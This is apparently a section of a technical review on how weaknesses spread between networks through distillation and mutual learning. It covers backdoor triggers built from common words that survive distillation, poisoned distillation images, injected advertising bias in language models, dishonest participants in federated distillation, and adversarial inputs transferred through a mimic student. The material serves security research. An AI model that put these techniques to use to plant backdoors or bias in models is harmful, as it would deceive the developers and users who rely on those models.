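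Halving a change in weights may cut unsafe answers by more than half. König and colleagues found that halving the strength of a shift in activations, from 4 to 2, cut Llama-2's unsafe rate from 94% to 14% and Qwen's from 83% to 23%. If changes in weights behave the same way, two peers that each moved halfway toward the other could both end up with unsafe rates much closer to the safer peer's. The two-peer calculation for refusals was less reassuring because the more certain peer had more influence, whether or not it was safe. If both peers started with the same weakness, their outputs would already agree, so matching them would not correct it.

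## Backdoors, dishonest peers and attacks that work on both networks

Traits passed on through subliminal learning appear on ordinary prompts, so a developer who tests the student has a fair chance of noticing them. A backdoor is harder to find, because the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare word. A weakness can also pass between networks when one participant deliberately sends false outputs, or when an attack built on one network works on another.

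### Why most backdoors don't reach the student

If the trigger never appears in the distillation data, the teacher never shows the planted behaviour there and the student has nothing to copy.

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested whether six existing backdoors would pass from teacher to student. Each backdoor made a Llama 2 model answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. They distilled each model into a clean Llama 2 chat model by matching soft outputs on Alpaca, a popular collection of general instructions. With the trigger, the teachers gave harmful answers to 10.3% to 93.3% of 300 harmful requests, and the students to 0.7% to 5.7%. The teacher with the 93.3% rate produced a student with a rate of 2.0%. Three of the six students were no more harmful with the trigger than without it.

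The trigger words appeared in at most about 1% of Alpaca's instructions. Attackers choose rare triggers so that nobody sets them off by accident, but that rarity also keeps the backdoor out of the student. The teachers and students were all versions of Llama 2, so using closely related models wasn't enough to pass the backdoor on.

### Backdoors that survive

De Muri and colleagues then built a backdoor that does survive. Its trigger combines several words that are each common in the distillation data but rarely occur together. The teacher's answers to ordinary instructions look normal, but each trigger word slightly raises the probability of the planted behaviour. The student learns these small increases from the soft outputs, and they combine when all the words appear together.

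Suppose a single trigger word raises the teacher's probability of starting a harmful answer from 0.01% to 0.2%. A reader of the teacher's text would hardly ever see such an answer, but the word adds about 3 to its log-odds. If the student adds up the effects of three such words, its log-odds rise from −9.2 to −0.2, a probability of about 45%.

An experiment on the training data supports this explanation. De Muri and colleagues removed every Alpaca example that contained a trigger word, then put the examples back in stages. The more they put back, the better the backdoor worked on the student. Most of the effect came from examples that contained only one of the trigger words.

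The attacker has to guess which data the developer will use for distillation. The table shows the results when the attacker chose the trigger words for Alpaca and the developer used either Alpaca or other data. The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and the student was a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. In a second version of the backdoor, the trigger made the model reply in French.

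| Distillation data | Harmful answers: clean teacher's student, no trigger | Backdoored teacher's student, no trigger | Backdoored teacher's student, trigger | French replies with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (guessed correctly) | 10.0% | 1.9% | 23.9% | 62.8% |
| User conversations | 9.0% | 2.2% | 7.8% | 13.4% |
| Programming | 9.0% | 2.3% | 8.9% | 50.2% |
| Maths | 20.0% | 15.8% | 24.0% | 10.6% |

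When the guess was correct, the trigger raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.9% to 23.9%. When it was wrong, the students distilled on conversations and programming gave harmful answers about four times as often with the trigger as without it. Even with the trigger, they gave harmful answers no more often than a clean teacher's student did without it. The backdoored teacher had been trained to refuse harmful requests that lacked the trigger, which probably made its students safer by default. For the students distilled on maths, most of the harmful behaviour appeared even without the trigger.

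The French version is a clearer test, because students of a clean teacher never replied in French. The attack still succeeded 10.6% to 50.2% of the time when the attacker guessed the wrong dataset, so the attacker doesn't need to know the exact data. De Muri and colleagues attribute this to trigger words that also appear in the other English datasets.

These rates also depend on how the developer trains the student. With larger training steps, the rate of harmful answers to triggered requests rose from 23.9% to 59.6%, although the student's score on a knowledge test fell from 0.60 to 0.51. With LoRA, larger steps raised the rate from 22.9% to 48.2% and barely affected the knowledge score. De Muri and colleagues call their method robust to such choices, which is true in the sense that some of the backdoor always survived.

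The backdoor could pass from teacher to student without shared starting weights. A Mistral student of a Llama 2 teacher replied in French 68.6% of the time with the trigger and 3.3% without it. When the backdoor was meant to trigger harmful answers instead, the Mistral student gave them 20.7% of the time with the trigger and 21.1% without it. That student had become unsafe in general, which an ordinary safety test would reveal.

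### Poisoned data and biased teachers

A student can acquire a backdoor even when its teacher has none. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) left the teacher unchanged and poisoned the images used for distillation. They altered deer images so that the teacher mistook them for frogs, and added a small white square to each. The student learned to associate the square with frogs. It then misclassified about 75% of deer images that carried the square but were otherwise unaltered, even when only 10% of the deer images used for distillation had been poisoned (500 images, or 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set). The result covers only one pair of classes in that dataset.

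In the same experiments, a clean teacher did protect the student against an ordinary backdoor, which puts the square on normal deer images and labels them as frogs. This backdoor worked nearly every time when the student learned only from labels, but almost never when the student learned only from the teacher, which still recognised the deer. Ma and colleagues got around this protection by choosing images that the teacher already misclassified.

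A poisoned teacher can also pass on a bias that needs no secret trigger. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, added 25 examples with advertisements for an invented brand to a teacher's 10,000 training examples. The teacher promoted the brand in 69.4% of its product-review summaries, and its student did so in 76.9%. The error ranges overlap, so the results don't establish that the student was more biased than the teacher.

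The evidence of amplification is stronger for tasks that neither model had seen in this training. When the attacker spread 50 poisoned examples over many tasks, the brand appeared in 5.6% of the teacher's answers to unseen tasks and 33.4% of the student's. The student had learned from a larger set of biased answers from the teacher, which may have made the bias more general.

Product reviews, unlike a rare trigger, were part of the distillation data, so the student saw the biased behaviour many times. Anyone reading the data could also have seen the advertisements, but the automatic filters Chaudhari and colleagues tried didn't catch them. The rate of biased answers was up to 4% higher when the student matched soft outputs than when it copied text.

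### Backdoors between peers

None of these experiments trained the teacher on the student's outputs. The protection against rare triggers should still hold for peers, because it depends on what is in the exchanged data, not on whether the teacher is fixed. If the trigger never appears in that data, the clean peer has no examples of the triggered behavior to copy. But the backdoored peer would probably keep its backdoor, because it is never trained on the clean peer's responses to the trigger.

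A trigger made of common words could work less well between peers than with a fixed teacher. De Muri's teacher gave the planted behaviour the same slightly raised probability throughout training. A backdoored peer would also learn from its clean partner, which gives that behaviour a lower probability. The signal should therefore shrink as the two networks come to agree, and both could end up with a weaker version of the backdoor.

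Poisoned exchange data is more dangerous for peers because both networks train on it. If the labels carry an ordinary backdoor, both peers can learn it, so there is no longer a clean partner like the one that protected Ma's student. The subtler attack's effect on peers is harder to predict, because Ma and colleagues selected images that fooled a finished teacher, whereas a peer's mistakes change during training.

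### Participants that send false predictions

Federated learning lets several participants train a shared network without pooling their private data. In the usual form, each participant trains a copy of the network on its own data and sends the weights to a central server, which averages them. In federated distillation, the participants instead send their networks' predictions on a public set of unlabelled examples, and the server trains its network to match the average prediction.

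Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024), in *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*, compared sharing weights with sharing predictions when some of 20 participants were dishonest. The task was to classify small photographs into ten classes. When participants shared weights, two dishonest ones sending random noise were enough to make the system collapse. When participants shared predictions, nine dishonest ones all gave the same randomly chosen label for each image, and accuracy fell only slightly, even with a plain average of the predictions.

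Part of the reason is that predictions have limits and weights don't. A single participant can move an average of weights anywhere by sending large enough numbers, but its probabilities must lie between zero and one. If a share $\alpha$ of the participants is dishonest, the server's target is

$$\bar Y = (1-\alpha)\,\bar Y_H + \alpha\,\bar Y_B$$

where $\bar Y_H$ is the average honest prediction and $\bar Y_B$ the average dishonest one. Roux and colleagues show that this changes the training gradient by at most

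$$C\alpha\,\|\bar Y_H - \bar Y_B\| \le \sqrt{2}\,C\alpha$$

because two lists of probabilities are never more than $\sqrt 2$ apart. The number $C$ depends on the network and the image, so the damage has a limit but need not be small.

The limit doesn't fully explain why nine participants did so little harm. If the eleven honest participants give "cat" an average of 0.8 and the nine dishonest ones all give "lorry" 1.0, the server's target has 0.44 for "cat" and 0.45 for "lorry", so the wrong class is slightly ahead. Random labels probably did little damage because the errors varied from image to image and gave the server's network no consistent pattern to learn.

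False predictions did more harm when they were chosen more deliberately. Roux and colleagues designed two attacks for this setting that disrupted training more than earlier ones did, even when the server used robust averaging, which replaces the mean with a statistic that outliers affect less, such as the median. If three participants give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0, the mean is 0.57 but the median is 0.8. Existing methods of this kind treated each example separately. Roux and colleagues' defence also takes account of how each participant behaved in earlier rounds, and it gave considerably better protection. They then found a way to disguise attacks, which made defences less effective again.

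Robust averaging can also perform poorly when every participant is honest, as Roux and colleagues report for Cronus, an earlier robust method. Dishonest participants are also harder to identify when some honest ones have unusual data. Roux and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by giving all participants similar data.

The protection also depends on sharing probabilities rather than raw logits, which have no upper limit. Yu, Zhu and Hu (2024), in *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures*, found that when participants share raw logits, attackers making up fewer than half of the group could substantially reduce accuracy on MNIST by rearranging and enlarging their logits. The paper also proposes a defence that gives less weight to participants whose logits lie far from an estimate of the honest ones, and reports that it resisted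 several attacks.

Both groups studied attackers who want to lower overall accuracy. For refusals, a participant that gives false outputs on only a few inputs could be more dangerous, because average accuracy would hardly change.

### A dishonest peer in mutual learning

These defences assume that most participants are honest. With two peers there is no majority, so if their outputs disagree, neither can tell from the disagreement which of them is wrong.

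In mutual learning, the correct label provides some protection that the server in federated distillation lacks. Since the label makes up half of each network's training target, a single dishonest peer among $K$ networks controls a share of

$$\frac{1}{2(K-1)}$$

With two networks, a dishonest peer controls half of the target. If it gives a wrong class a probability of 1.0, the target is split equally between that class and the right one. With four networks, the dishonest peer controls only a sixth of the target, although the honest networks may also pass on some of its errors.

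Language models often have no such label. When two models match each other's soft outputs on a harmful request, the matching loss favours refusal only if the partner's outputs do. A dishonest peer can also ignore its partner's outputs and keep sending the same false ones. It then acts as a fixed teacher, and the honest peer could end up copying its outputs fully instead of the two settling somewhere in between.

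### Attacks that fool both networks

Even if both peers are honest and the data is clean, an attacker may be able to build an adversarial input on one network and use it on the other. In *Model Mimic Attack*, Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues (2024) show how to do this with distillation. An attacker who can see only a network's soft outputs trains a student to match them, then uses PGD on the student to alter an image. If the altered image doesn't fool the original network, the attacker also trains the student on that network's output for the image and tries again. They prove that, under certain conditions, this process eventually produces an image that fools both networks in the same way.

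The altered images all lie within a fixed distance of the original, so an endless series of them can't stay far apart. Sooner or later a new one, $z'$, falls very close to an earlier failure, $z$, where the student $S$ has already learned to match the teacher $T$. If the difference between the two networks changes at a rate of at most $\beta$, then

$$\|S(z')-T(z')\| \le \|S(z)-T(z)\| + \beta\,\|z'-z\|$$

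Suppose the student and teacher differ by 0.02 at the earlier image, the new image is 0.004 away, and $\beta$ is 5. They can then differ by at most $0.02 + 5 \times 0.004 = 0.04$ at the new image. If the student gives a wrong class 0.60 and the right class 0.40, the teacher gives the wrong class at least 0.56 and the right one at most 0.44, so both networks misclassify the image.

The theorem assumes that:

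- the teacher stays fixed and reveals its soft outputs;
- every new student matches the teacher almost exactly on all the images used so far, including failed attacks;
- one limit on $\beta$ holds for every student;
- PGD manages to fool every new student.

The proof also relies on an unstated assumption that the student is wrong by a large margin compared with the mismatch between the networks. If no small change to an image can fool the teacher, a student that keeps matching it closely enough will eventually resist PGD too, so the theorem's last assumption will fail and the theorem won't apply.

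The experiments used ordinary, undefended teachers and are a weak test of the theorem. Against a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a very small student found its first successful attack after an average of 32.8 queries to the teacher, while a ResNet-18 student needed 530. These averages leave out attempts that failed. The small student started with only ten training images, so it can't have been a close copy of the teacher overall. Matching the teacher more closely through repeated training also made little difference. About 66% of the attacks built on the student fooled the teacher in the first round, and 68% in the tenth.

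Ordinary networks share many weaknesses even without distillation. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, Li, Gao and Wang (2023) trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 in the usual way, then tested PGD attacks built on one network against another. Among images that both networks classified correctly before the attack, 91.5% of the attacks that fooled the first network also fooled the second. Peers that train only on unaltered images would probably share most of their adversarial inputs too, whether or not they learned from each other.

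When peers were adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, however, attacks built on one worked no better on the other than attacks built on separately trained networks. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because several of its assumptions fail here. Both peers kept changing, and both learned from labels as well as from each other's outputs. More importantly, each network learned to match its partner's output on the original image, so the two never had to agree on the same attacked image. Adversarial training also makes each network harder to fool.

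The robust peers in CAT come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, because each learns mainly from its partner's output on the same attacked image. More attacks might therefore work on both peers, at least where both give wrong answers. But matching outputs on attacked images can also spread correct answers from one peer to the other.

Before training, two copies of one language model are identical, so any jailbreak that works on one works equally well on the other. The theorem doesn't apply directly to language models because it relies on small, continuous changes to an image. Lukyanov and colleagues leave language models for future work. If the copies exchange only harmless text, nothing in the exchange trains either to resist the jailbreaks they share.
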